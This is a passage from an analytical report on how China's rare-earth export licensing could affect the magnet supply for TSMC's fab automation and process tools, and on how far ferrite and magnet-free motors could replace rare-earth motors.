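| The magnets, from China to Japan | Yes | Yes |
| The complete vehicle, from Japan to Taiwan | No | Probably not: dysprosium is 0.06% of its value |
| A spare motor worth $1,000, from Japan to Taiwan | No | Yes: dysprosium is 1.5% of its value |
| A loose Chinese magnet, from Japan to Taiwan | No | Yes, whatever its value |
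| A vehicle with heavy-rare-earth-free magnets, from Japan to Taiwan | No | No |

At present, the vehicle's magnets need a Chinese licence only when they leave China. Once they are in Japan, the Japanese company can build them into a motor and ship the vehicle to Taiwan without Beijing's permission, provided this fits the end use stated in the original application. Passing on a loose magnet might break the end user's promise, even though it needs no further licence.

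If the October 2025 controls resumed, the Japanese company would also have to consider China's rules at the Japanese border. It would calculate

share = (mass of the listed Chinese rare earths × their price) ÷ value of the item.

Dysprosium makes up 0.06% of the vehicle's cost (0.03 kg × $1,000 per kg ÷ $50,000), which is below the 0.1% threshold. A spare motor contains half as much dysprosium but costs a fiftieth as much, so its share is 1.5%, fifteen times the threshold. The rule would therefore affect spare parts more than new machines, which is awkward for a fab that needs to keep its existing machines running.

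The result for the vehicle could easily change. If dysprosium doubled in price, the share would rise to 0.12% and the same vehicle would need a licence. Officials might also value the dysprosium differently, or count the whole magnet. It is also uncertain whether a complete vehicle falls under a list of "parts, components, and modules". But the notice comes with a model declaration for exporters to pass down the supply chain. That declaration treats a product that "can be used independently" as controlled if it exceeds 0.1%, so a careful company would calculate the share.

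The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers shipments to Taiwan. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here means outside the mainland's borders, so companies in Taiwan count as foreign exporters. But the original text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), describes destinations as countries and regions other than China, and Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. A lawyer could therefore argue that the rule doesn't cover a shipment from Japan to Taiwan. That exemption would be strange, since the rule singles out advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of them, and few exporters would want to test the argument.

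### What happened to magnet exports

MOFCOM publishes no regular count of the applications it approves and refuses, so outsiders mostly rely on customs data. In May 2025, the first full month of licensing, China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly a quarter of the amount a year before. That total includes magnets that never needed a licence, and the fall was so steep that some of those were probably delayed too while exporters and customs officers worked out what they contained. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of parts containing rare-earth magnets.

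Exports then recovered and reached record levels in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's (2026) DIGITIMES analysis, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*. Hsiao nevertheless sees a market increasingly dependent on Beijing's discretion, in which magnets flow freely to most of the world but China throttles supply to the United States and, since January, has restricted supply to Japan.

The record total is strong evidence against a general cut-off. It is weaker evidence that licences are easy to get, because magnets without heavy rare earths can raise the total while buyers of magnets that contain dysprosium still wait. Refusals of small orders also would not be noticeable in a national figure of thousands of tonnes. A motor maker that supplies fabs, for example, might need a few hundred kilograms of a particular grade.

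Magnet exports to the United States have fallen less sharply than the word "throttled" suggests. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, puts them at 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July. July's total was therefore about 640 tonnes, more than in August 2025. The August fall came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington and may have been political, but a one-month drop of this size could also reflect the timing of orders.

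Figures for rare earths as a whole are harder to interpret. Export volume fell by 8.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. In October alone, export value rose by 45% to $82.24 million, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Higher prices could explain much of the difference, and neither figure covers magnets separately.

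The published figures do not track licensed magnets bound for Taiwan over time, or list which motor makers had waited and for how long. That information would be more useful to TSMC than any of these figures. If Hsiao is right about "most of the world", Taiwan's direct supply has probably been normal, but many of the magnets its fabs use arrive inside equipment from Japan and the United States, the two countries where Hsiao sees restrictions.

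### The yttrium and scandium shortages

The clearest case of licensing trouble in the chip industry involves yttrium and scandium, which are on the April list but are not needed for motor magnets. In February 2026, Taipei Times carried a Reuters report that shortages of both were worsening among suppliers to American aerospace and semiconductor companies. China exported 17 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months after the April controls began, down about 95% from 333 tonnes in the previous eight months. The decline continued after the October 2025 truce.

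Yttrium is used in coatings that protect engine and turbine parts from heat. Two North American companies that buy it for coatings had temporarily paused production, and one of them was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save material for larger ones. Yttrium's price was about 69 times what it had been a year earlier. Jet-engine and chip production had not yet suffered.

Scandium is closer to TSMC's business because chipmakers use it in components for 5G phones and base stations. The world produces only a few tens of tonnes a year. Two industry sources told Reuters that American chipmakers had waited longer for new scandium licences in recent months and had asked Washington for help. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought stocks would probably last months rather than years.

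Many of these chipmakers had been buying scandium through suppliers in other countries, but China could still identify them because it requires applicants to declare the end user. An unnamed American official believed that Beijing was deliberately targeting the semiconductor industry. The official had an interest in saying so while Washington was negotiating with Beijing, and a tiny market with sensitive uses might see long delays without any such plan. Whatever Beijing's intent, buying through a third country gave these chipmakers limited protection, and a chipmaker that relies on Japanese motors with Chinese magnets is in a similar position.

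### Whether the Japan restrictions reach motor makers

In January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military, for military purposes, and for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military power. The ban covers goods on China's dual-use list, to which the April notice added the seven elements and three kinds of magnet. It can therefore affect a Japanese magnet or motor maker, but as worded it should stop only orders with a military connection. A company that makes motors for both wafer vehicles and warships would have more trouble showing that an order has no such connection than one that makes them only for wafer vehicles.

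Trade data suggest the controls have had a wider effect. China exported about 212 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to Japan in August 2026, 17.1% less than a year earlier, after a 52.2% fall in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Japanese factories that make their own magnets depend more on the materials used to produce them. In August, their imports of Chinese rare-earth metals fell by 11.2%, and their imports of Chinese rare-earth compounds fell by 48%.

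Weak demand alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since exports of other strategic materials to Japan also fell, with unwrought tungsten down 94.7%. But 212 tonnes of magnets in a month is far from an embargo. Civilian buyers are evidently still getting licences or buying magnets that don't need them. The compounds figure also combines elements that magnet makers need with others they don't, so we can't conclude from it that production of motor magnets has fallen by close to half.

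### Companies that China has barred by name

China can also cut off individual companies. Chinese exporters may not supply dual-use goods to companies on its control list, and companies on its watch list, such as Subaru, face closer checks. In June 2026 MOFCOM announced that it would refuse export permits for dual-use goods, including rare earths and magnets, to ten American companies, according to Sadden (2026), a report for S&P Global.

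A month later it named 14 organisations in the European Union, including Lafert, an Italian maker of electric motors. SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026), an analysis by the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, calls this a "watchlist" but describes an outright ban, under which exporters had to end current transactions immediately and companies outside China could not supply the 14 with Chinese dual-use goods either. So China's controls already apply to foreign sellers when the buyer is on the list, despite the suspension of Notice No. 61.

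This is the most worrying part of the record for a company in TSMC's position. The ban came one day after the EU added 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies to its own list in a round of sanctions against Russia, and SMM reports that observers widely read it as retaliation. A fab could lose access to a particular motor because of a dispute over Ukraine. Customers cannot easily foresee such a ban, and the motor maker may have had no way to avoid it.

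Barred companies can also regain access. Sixteen American entities have been on the control list since April 2025. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM suspended the ban on them for another two months, to carry out what it called the consensus of the eighth round of trade talks with the United States. Exporters would still have to apply for licences, and MOFCOM would approve applications that met the rules, its spokesperson said in a statement on Xinhua's Chinese-language site.

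### A general cut-off or selective pressure

MOFCOM has promised much the same to everyone. In October 2025 it said that the range of controlled goods was limited and that it would grant licenses for compliant applications, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), a translation of its spokesperson's remarks. By August 2026, experts in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), a state-media report, were describing a shift to more comprehensive, "rules-based" management. Record magnet exports are good evidence for this account as it applies to ordinary civilian trade, because a government trying to deprive foreign industry of magnets would be unlikely to let it buy more than ever.

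The promise is otherwise difficult to test, because MOFCOM also decides which applications comply. The timing of China's controls is hard to explain by non-proliferation alone. In November 2025, after a summit, China suspended its October rule on foreign magnets with traces of Chinese dysprosium, though any threat those magnets posed to its security had presumably not changed. Non-proliferation alone also doesn't easily explain why the 16 American companies' access now depends on a two-month extension. A buyer therefore can't tell from the rules alone whether it will get its magnets.

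None of this is evidence that China has refused a licence for a magnet in TSMC's equipment. A complete halt in supply to Taiwan would also differ sharply from how Beijing has used the controls so far. Delays and the sudden loss of one supplier are much more plausible because both have already happened to other companies. TSMC's exposure to them depends on how many of its machines use the three kinds of magnet on the April list and whether the motors come from one maker or several.

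## Which machines in a chip plant use rare-earth magnets

There is no public inventory of the motors in a TSMC fab. Equipment makers describe how their machines move but rarely name the magnet material, so an outsider can often tell that a machine needs magnets but has to infer that they contain rare earths. Almost nothing is public about the magnets' dysprosium or terbium content, which determines whether the April 2025 controls apply to them.

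### Moving pods along the ceiling

Wafers travel between machines in sealed plastic boxes called front-opening unified pods. Each pod usually carries 20 or more wafers that need the same processing (Romauch and Hartl, 2016, *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*). Fabs build chips in layers, so each batch returns to the same kinds of machine many times, and the pods are constantly moving.

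Most pods travel overhead. A vehicle hanging from a ceiling rail stops above a machine and lowers the pod on belts to the load port, a shelf at the machine's front. This is the main transport system in fabs that use 300 mm wafers, according to Muratec's *AMHS for Semiconductor Fab. [OHT]*, a product page from a leading Japanese maker. In *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a fab track with 608 destinations, fleets of 100 to 200 vehicles, and one to two new transport jobs per second. The higher rate equals about 170,000 jobs a day.

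Each vehicle needs one drive to travel and another to lift. Muratec's G3X vehicle travels by linear motor, which pushes in a straight line instead of turning a shaft, and the motor's magnets lie along the track, according to Muratec's *Cleanroom Transport Systems*. The vehicle draws electric power by induction, without touching a conductor. Muratec (2026) says it chose a linear motor for cleanliness, because the motor needs no gearbox or drive wheels and so fewer parts shed particles or need maintenance. A separate motor drives the hoist belt, according to the market-research firm Global Info Research. That motor has to be compact and hold a pod of wafers steady, so a rotary motor with rare-earth magnets would be a natural choice, though Muratec does not specify one.

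Muratec does not name the material of the track magnets either. Neodymium is plausible, since a patent reproduced by USPTO.report describes a linear motor with neodymium-iron-boron magnets under a film that stops them shedding dust, which would suit a cleanroom. But that patent isn't for a fab vehicle, and ferrite magnets would be cheaper for a long track.

The amount of magnet material a fab needs depends heavily on whether the magnets are on the vehicles or along the track. Suppose a fab has 200 vehicles and 10 km of track (all figures here are invented). If each vehicle carries 1 kg of magnets, the fleet contains 200 kg. If the magnets lie along the track at 1 kg per metre, the fab needs 10 tonnes. Track magnets have no moving parts and should rarely fail, so a shortage would mostly affect companies building or extending fabs.

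### Storing and loading wafers

A pod often has to wait for its next machine, sometimes in a stocker, an automated cupboard in which a small crane moves pods between shelves. Stockers stand throughout a fab, often at the end of a row of machines beside the main aisle, according to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017). Muratec's *Clean Factory Automation Systems* also lists conveyors, vehicles that drive on the floor, and stockers that hold wafers without their pods. Cranes and floor vehicles usually run on servo motors, whose controllers continually measure and correct the motor's position. Modern servo motors commonly contain neodymium magnets.

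Fabs can avoid some of these motors by storing pods on shelves that hang beside the ceiling track. The overhead vehicles can leave pods there directly, so the shelves need no crane. Muratec also sells these shelves and promotes them as a way to do without traditional stockers.

At the load port, small drives clamp the pod and open its door, and a robot takes out one wafer at a time. In many process tools, a second robot passes the wafer between chambers in a vacuum. These robots generally use servo motors too. In some vacuum robots, the magnets are inside the vacuum and the coils outside, with a thin wall between them, so no turning shaft has to pass through a seal. The wall widens the gap the magnetic field has to cross, which makes a strong magnet more useful.

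China Economic Review quotes only the general term "factory-automation equipment", so it is unclear whether TSMC's question covered these robots. They load wafers, so they could count as automation equipment, but many come built into a process tool whose maker chooses the motors.

### Who makes the automation equipment

Two Japanese companies are prominent in overhead transport. Murata Machinery, which sells under the Muratec name, is based in Kyoto, according to *MURATA MACHINERY, LTD*, its profile at the chip industry association SEMI. Daifuku makes cleanroom transport, warehouse and airport baggage systems. Envalith's company profile *DAIFUKU CO., LTD* lists TSMC among its major customers. Daifuku is therefore an obvious company for TSMC to have asked about motors, but no published account identifies it as one of the suppliers.

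Daifuku's Cleanway vehicles can deliver pods by hoist or fork, according to the product catalogue DirectIndustry, which does not specify the motor type. The market-research seller GII also lists smaller makers, including SEMES, SFA Engineering and SYNUS Tech of South Korea, and Mirle Automation and Kenmec Mechanical Engineering of Taiwan.

The concentration in Japan matters because China has restricted some exports to Japan since January 2026, and its magnet shipments there have fallen. So a Japanese vehicle maker may have more trouble getting a Chinese licence than a Taiwanese fab would. However, Muratec developed a linear motor for one of its warehouse systems, so it has some ability to redesign a motor itself. A vehicle maker that buys standard motors would depend on what the motor companies offer.

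Daifuku's orders rose 31.6% to about ¥440 billion in the first half of its 2026 financial year, with strong demand for cleanroom systems and other products, according to Quartr's *Daifuku Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026). Daifuku may still have to buy magnets for many of the machines ordered.

### Magnets in process tools

Lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer, and many inspection machines scan it for faults. Both need a stage, a platform that moves the wafer quickly and then holds it in an exact position or moves it at an exact speed. In advanced lithography, magnetic forces both push the stage and hold it up, so it doesn't rub against anything. Equipment-industry sources cited by TrendForce attribute the nanometre-level precision of these machines to rare-earth magnets in their brushless motors and magnetic levitation systems.

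Many etching and deposition machines work in a vacuum. Turbomolecular pumps produce it with blades that spin tens of thousands of times a minute. A permanent-magnet motor often drives the blades, and magnetic bearings sometimes support them. The larger pumps downstream often use induction motors, which contain no permanent magnets.

Some deposition machines coat a wafer with metal by bombarding a metal plate with ions, which knock atoms off the plate and onto the wafer. Magnets behind the plate trap electrons near its surface, and the trapped electrons produce more ions, so the coating builds up faster. These magnets are commonly neodymium. Switching to rare-earth-free motors would not replace them, because they are not part of a motor.

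### Why a stage is harder to change than a vehicle

An overhead vehicle can stop a millimetre from its target and still deliver its pod, because pins on the load port fit into grooves under the pod and guide it into place. A lithography stage must be accurate to within a few nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, because each new layer of the chip must line up with the layers below it.

Heat is one reason why this makes weaker magnets a problem, since the motor needs more current and runs hotter. A silicon wafer 300 mm across grows by about 8 nanometres when it warms by a hundredth of a degree:

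0.3 m × 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per °C × 0.01°C ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ m

Lithography engineers correct for much of this expansion, but a new source of heat would require new corrections. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which air absorbs, so their stages are kept in a vacuum, with no air to carry the heat away. By contrast, if a vehicle's motor runs a few degrees hotter, the wafers inside the pod will hardly be affected.

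Making up for a weak magnet with a bigger one also adds weight. If the magnet is on the moving part, the stage then needs still more force to accelerate. The extra weight matters less in a vehicle, which has seconds or minutes to make its trip, than in a stage, which repeats short, fast movements for every chip on the wafer.

TSMC may also have more influence over the makers of overhead transport vehicles than over ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography. Global Info Research valued the whole market for these vehicles in chip plants at $688 million in 2023. ASML sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in the third quarter of 2026 alone and expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). A company with more orders than it can fill has little reason to redesign a motor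 for one customer, even a large one. This could explain why TSMC began with automation equipment, but TSMC has not given its reasons.

### What toolmakers have said about their supply

ASML has said the most on this subject. Its machines need rare-earth magnets, according to *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025). The article also reports that in October 2025, days after China announced its wider controls, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the company had inventory and alternatives. He didn't name the alternatives, which could have been other suppliers, other materials or both. He was more concerned about the following three years, and thought it important that trade continue without such limits during that time.

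Dassen told Bloomberg that ASML and its suppliers had the materials they needed for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. That is about as long as the 45 working days that China's commerce ministry may take to decide on a licence application. ASML could probably wait out one slow decision, but a refusal or a second delay would be more serious. ASML's stocks would also last a much shorter time than the one to two years that Cliff Hou of TSMC mentioned later that month, so a fab could have ample supplies of its own and still wait for a machine.

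TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that ASML's shipments could be delayed by several weeks. It also cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the company was exploring other options with allies in the Netherlands and the United States. ASML's record sales a year later suggest that no large delay followed, although the suspension of the October 2025 controls removed much of the risk.

Less is known about the other toolmakers. Zuhair says Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of process tools, and ASML rely more on rare earths than TSMC does, but includes no statement from Tokyo Electron. Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron is exposed to China's restrictions on Japan.

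The best-documented problem is further up the supply chain. In July 2026, China barred 14 European organisations from receiving dual-use goods, including Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that supplies coatings and precision parts. Sindlhauser is part of ASML's supply chain and could go out of business within months because of the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*, which draws on a Bloomberg report citing unnamed sources.

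Guancha's *欧盟找上中方：放过这家德企吧，毕竟是阿斯麦供应商* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Sindlhauser depended almost entirely on China for rare earths and had done little to find other suppliers. The German and Bavarian governments were helping it look for other suppliers and ways to recycle the rare earths it had. In October, the EU was negotiating for China to take Sindlhauser off its list in return for the EU lifting restrictions on a Chinese company.

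Sindlhauser is short of coating materials, so its case is not evidence that ASML lacks magnets, but it does show how a company that a chipmaker may never have heard of can lose its supply. European officials believed that China found Sindlhauser through the details that foreign companies submit for Chinese licences, which include photographs of the finished product. Makers of magnets and motors for fab equipment must submit the same kind of information.

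### Three kinds of exposure

A chipmaker can depend on rare earths through the materials it consumes, the spare parts for its installed machines, and the new machines it has ordered. The assurances Taiwan's economy ministry gave in October 2025 mainly concerned materials, since the ministry compared the newly controlled elements with those that chip processes need.

Fabs have to keep buying rare-earth materials because making wafers uses them up. For example, fabs polish wafers flat with a slurry that can contain cerium oxide. Equipment makers cited by TrendForce thought cerium oxide would be hard to replace if China controlled cerium. Neither the April nor the October list includes cerium, so the ministry's assurance is reasonable for this slurry. It is weaker for scandium, which had required a licence since April and which American chipmakers later struggled to obtain. TrendForce also cites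 an analyst's estimate that TSMC bought about 30% of the consumables for its more advanced chips from China, but that figure appears to cover all kinds of consumables.

Magnets don't get used up, so a fab needs spares only when something breaks. Bearings, cables and electronics generally fail long before magnets do, but a technician may have to replace the whole motor, including its magnets. There is no public data on how often this happens in a TSMC fab. A hypothetical fab with 200 vehicles and two motors in each would need eight new motors a year if 2% failed annually. The need would be small at any plausible failure rate.

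A new fab of the same size would need all 400 motors before it could run at full capacity, as many as the existing fab would use for repairs in 50 years. It would also need stages, pumps and perhaps a magnetic track. TSMC therefore probably needs magnets most for its expansion, and other companies order most of those magnets. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC acknowledges that its operations and expansion depend on equipment from a limited number of suppliers.

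The ministry can't tell whether those suppliers will have enough magnets from its comparison of elements or from its account of where Taiwan buys its rare-earth products. It may still be right about spare parts and new machines, but to know, it would need to ask the machine makers, as TSMC has apparently begun to do.

### How a shortage would spread

If China stopped licensing magnet exports, the machines already in a fab would keep running. Motor makers would run short first, followed by the companies that build their motors into vehicles and process tools. Some of these companies might have only a few months of stock. TSMC would then start to receive machines late, and its new fabs would open late or below full capacity. An outsider might not recognise the cause, since ASML already expects to fall short of demand and its customers are used to waiting.

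Repairs would become difficult later, as fabs and their suppliers ran out of spare motors. A fab could delay this by taking motors from machines it uses less. EconoTimes mentions that both repairs and expansion could become harder, but doesn't estimate when.

The effect on output would depend on which machine failed. A fab with 200 overhead vehicles can lose a few without much harm, and the others may even meet less traffic, since large fleets get congested. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, taking the shortest route worked best with 100 vehicles, but a method that adapted to traffic did better with 150 or 200. However, the vehicles share one-way tracks, so one that breaks down in a bad place can hold up those behind it until someone removes it. If the crane in a stocker fails, the pods inside may be stuck. A lithography machine with a failed stage can't process any wafers, and a fab has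 far fewer of these machines than vehicles.

The evidence becomes thinner with each step from Beijing to the fab:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chinese controls delay or stop supplies to foreign manufacturers | Documented in several industries |
| A company that supplies toolmakers runs short | Reported for Sindlhauser's coating materials, but not for magnets |
| A toolmaker delivers late for lack of magnets | Predicted for ASML in 2025, with no confirmed case |
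| A fab can't replace a failed motor | Inferred from how fabs work |
| A fab loses output | No publicly known case |

Chipmakers rarely explain small losses of output, so a few brief stoppages could have gone unnoticed. A long stoppage at TSMC would be hard to hide from its customers and investors, and none has become public since the controls began in April 2025.

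## Whether motors without rare earths can do the work

Motors without rare earths are common. Induction motors, which contain no magnets, drive most industrial pumps and fans, and Mitsuba already mass-produces a rare-earth-free motor for windscreen wipers. TSMC's suppliers could therefore obtain such motors today. They need to find out how much bigger a substitute would be, how much hotter or less smoothly it would run, and whether a particular machine could tolerate that. Nearly all the published tests come from electric cars and industrial drives. The exceptions discussed here are a pump motor and an experimental arm for moving wafers.

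### Torque and the size of the rotor

A typical permanent-magnet motor has coils in a fixed outer part, the stator, and magnets on a rotor that turns inside it. A narrow air gap separates the rotor from the stator. The magnets' field crosses the gap and pushes on the current in the coils, and the coils push back on the magnets. A controller keeps switching the current from coil to coil so that this push keeps turning the rotor in the same direction.

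Torque is force times radius. If A is the current per metre of the rotor's circumference (the "current loading"), the force on each square metre of rotor surface is B × A, where B is the magnetic flux density in the air gap. For a rotor of radius r, length L and volume V = πr²L, the torque is

T = B × A × 2πrL × r = 2 × B × A × V

For a given rotor volume, torque is proportional to the magnetic field, B. In a real motor the field and the current both vary around the circumference, which lowers the torque by roughly the same factor whatever the magnet. A designer can also raise the current, A, but more current heats the coils.

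### Remanence, coercivity and energy product

Remanence, written Br, is the flux density that a fully magnetised magnet keeps when iron closes the loop around it with no gap. Coercivity is the reverse field needed to cancel that flux. The energy product combines the two and, according to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap*, corresponds to twice the work that a magnet can do.

| Magnet | Remanence (T) | Coercivity (kA/m) | Energy product (kJ/m³) |
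|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium (grade N35) | 1.23 | 890 | 280 |
| Samarium-cobalt | 0.9–1.1 | 650–850 | 150–240 |
| Ferrite (grade Y30) | 0.40 | 250 | 32 |
| Iron nitride (laboratory) | 1.0 | Similar to good ferrite | 80 |

The neodymium and ferrite values come from *Electromagnetic Analysis of Ferrite Spoke-Type PMSM for Light-Duty EVs* (Ghalavand, Ilamparithi and colleagues, 2026). The samarium-cobalt ranges are typical of commercial grades. N35 is a weak grade of neodymium magnet, and the best grades have a remanence near 1.5 T. The remanence and energy product of iron nitride come from 2024 slides by Niron Magnetics, the company developing the material.

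A magnet with high enough coercivity has an energy product of about Br² ÷ 4μ₀, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. This gives 32 kJ/m³ for ferrite, which matches the table. It gives about 200 kJ/m³ for iron nitride, but Niron's figure is only 80 because the material loses its magnetisation too easily. *Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) describes a "considerable performance gap" between ferrite and rare-earth magnets. Developers of new magnets mostly hope to fill that gap rather than match neodymium.

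### How much bigger a ferrite motor has to be

Suppose a rotor has magnets on its surface, facing the air gap. If the iron in the motor carries flux easily, the flux density in the gap is approximately

B = Br ÷ (1 + μg/l)

where g is the width of the gap, l the thickness of the magnet and μ its permeability relative to air, about 1.05. With a 1 mm gap and 4 mm magnets, the bottom line is 1 + 1.05 × 1/4, or 1.26. A good neodymium magnet (Br = 1.25 T) then gives about 0.99 T in the gap and a ferrite magnet (0.40 T) about 0.32 T.

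At equal current loading, the ferrite motor therefore needs about 3.1 times the rotor volume for the same torque. If the length stays the same, the rotor needs about 1.8 times the radius, because volume grows with the square of the radius. Thicker magnets hardly help, since doubling the ferrite to 8 mm raises the flux density only to 0.35 T, and no thickness can raise it above 0.40 T.

Designers get round this limit by concentrating the flux. In a spoke-type rotor, the magnets stand on edge like the spokes of a wheel, with wedges of iron between them. The two magnets on either side of a wedge both push flux into it, and the flux leaves through the wedge's outer face, which is smaller than the two magnet faces together. If C is the ratio of those areas,

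B = C × Br ÷ (1 + 2Cμg/l)

With C = 2.5 and ferrite magnets 10 mm thick, the flux density in the 1 mm gap is about 0.66 T. The ferrite rotor now needs only 1.5 times the volume of the surface-magnet neodymium rotor. Real designs do somewhat worse because some flux leaks through the steel that holds the magnets in place.

Ghalavand and colleagues compared ferrite and neodymium motors for light electric vehicles in a simulation. They put three rotors into the same stator and ran them at 200 revolutions per minute. A 20-pole ferrite spoke rotor gave 49.5 N·m, more than the 44.5 N·m from a rotor with neodymium magnets on its surface. A 10-pole ferrite rotor gave 31.3 N·m. The torque of the ferrite motors also varied more, by roughly 6–7%, compared with less than 0.15% for the neodymium motor.

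This result is encouraging for slow machines that need high torque, which would include some robots, but the comparison slightly favored ferrite. The neodymium rotor had a weak grade of magnet in the simplest arrangement, and neodymium magnets can also be set as spokes. A very good neodymium motor would be harder for ferrite to match.

### Ferrite motors on the test bench

*Integrated Design and Experimental Verification of a Ferrite Spoke Permanent Magnet Motor* (2026) reports the published test closest to use in a chip plant. In it, a Korean-funded team describes a 4 kW motor for the pumps that serve semiconductor process tools. The motor had to fit in the space of an existing induction motor. The team kept the outer diameter of 140 mm and shortened the magnetic core from 85 mm to 65 mm.

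At 7,000 revolutions per minute, the ferrite prototype produced 4.03 kW at 93.1% efficiency. The team simulated the induction motor at a slightly lower speed and power and got an efficiency of 86.2%. The ferrite motor lost about 300 W as heat, and the induction motor about 600 W. The ferrite motor was designed for water cooling, and the hottest part of its windings reached 57.4°C.

Vibration was harder to control. Magnets pull towards the steel teeth of the stator even when no current flows, so the rotor tends to turn in small jerks, an effect called cogging. The prototype's peak-to-peak cogging torque was about 7% of its rated torque, 35% higher than predicted. The team listed manufacturing tolerances among the possible causes. In simulations, the first design's torque varied by 51% under load. Reshaping the rotor and the stator teeth cut this to below 10%, but the team did not measure the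 variation on the prototype. A version with 10 magnetic poles instead of eight had started out much smoother, but the team rejected it because a factory would have had to magnetise it in five steps instead of one.

Ferrite's low coercivity caused less trouble. In a simulation at three times the rated current, the magnets permanently lost only 0.2% of their effect. Heat is also less dangerous than in a neodymium motor, because ferrite's coercivity rises with temperature. A ferrite motor is most at risk when cold, which is rarely a problem in a cleanroom.

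The pump motor replaced an induction motor, so the test doesn't show that ferrite can replace neodymium. A pump also turns steadily in one direction, while a hoist or a robot has to start, stop and hold a position.

Danyang Cui of University West in Sweden compared ferrite and neodymium car motors in a doctoral thesis, reported in Evertiq's *Hennes forskning kan innebära slutet för sällsynta jordartsmetaller* (2026). Cui used data on 185 electric car models to set the requirements for a ferrite motor, designed a spoke-type motor in simulation and built a prototype. The tests confirmed the simulations, and the motor performed similarly to a conventional neodymium motor. It used less energy over the driving cycle, but ferrite magnets are weaker, so the motor can need more material and be heavier. Cui had no industrial partner, and a manufacturer would still have to test reliability and lifetime.

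Manufacturers have made ferrite for decades, and Ghalavand and colleagues put its price at $2–5 a kilogram, against $80–100 for neodymium magnets. The doubts about ferrite motors concern their size, weight and smoothness.

### Motors that need no magnets

In an induction motor, the stator's moving magnetic field generates currents in metal bars on the rotor, and those currents turn the rotor into an electromagnet. The motor is cheap and robust, and without magnets it has no magnetic cogging. But the rotor currents produce heat in the part of the motor that is hardest to cool. They flow only while the rotor turns more slowly than the stator's field, so the field must keep moving, and heating the rotor, even when the motor is holding a load still.

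Two theses from Cranfield University compared ferrite motors with standard induction motors. *Investigation of novel multi-layer spoke-type ferrite interior permanent magnet machines* (2017) compared motors with identical stator cores, rotors of the same size and equal heat loss in the stator windings, and found that the ferrite motor had higher torque density and efficiency. In the tests in *Investigation and analysis of two-layer spoke-type ferrite interior permanent magnet machine* (2019), the ferrite motor also did better on efficiency, power density and speed range. Counting the pump motor, ferrite outperformed induction in three comparisons, all of industrial drives. A supplier short of space would probably try ferrite first.

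A synchronous reluctance motor has neither magnets nor rotor currents. Its rotor is a stack of steel sheets with curved slots, so flux passes easily in one direction and with difficulty in another. The rotor turns to line up its easy direction with the stator's field, as a compass needle lines up with the Earth's. The standard torque equation shows how this differs from a magnet motor:

T = 1.5p × [λi_q + (L_d − L_q) × i_d × i_q]

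Here p is the number of pole pairs and λ is the magnets' flux through the coils. The current has two parts, i_d along the rotor's magnetic axis and i_q at right angles to it, and L_d and L_q measure how easily flux passes in those directions. The first term inside the brackets is torque from the magnets, and the second is torque from the shape of the steel. A synchronous reluctance motor has only the second, so a designer must make L_d and L_q as different as possible. The ferrite spoke motor simulated by Ghalavand and colleagues was not designed mainly to produce torque this way, but it still got about 2.9 of its 49.5 N·m from the second term.

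Manufacturers already sell synchronous reluctance motors for pumps and fans. These motors are usually more efficient than induction motors, and their rotors stay cooler. However, they need more current for the same power, which requires larger electronics, and their torque tends to pulsate. They are also larger than neodymium motors of the same torque. Adding ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, to the rotor slots improves the torque and makes better use of the current. For many machines, this hybrid is more attractive than a pure reluctance motor or a pure permanent-magnet motor.

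A switched reluctance motor has teeth on both the rotor and the stator. The controller energises one pair of coils, which pulls the nearest rotor teeth into line, then switches to the next pair. The rotor is only shaped steel, so it can withstand heat and high speed. But the torque arrives in pulses, and the pull also squeezes the stator, which makes the motor loud and prone to vibrate. Control electronics can smooth the pulses, but this usually reduces the torque somewhat.

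Switched reluctance motors also produce modest torque for their size. *A New Switched Reluctance Motor with Embedded Permanent Magnets for Transportation Electrification* (2024) compares eight earlier motors, most of them switched reluctance designs, whose torque ranged from about 3.8 to 6.9 N·m per litre. The paper's own motor reached 10.5 N·m per litre with permanent magnets added to the stator. Such a motor avoids rare earths only if its magnets contain none, and the figures come from motors for transport. Switched reluctance is the least appealing of the established types for a fab, where vibration can disturb neighbouring machines.

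### Iron nitride

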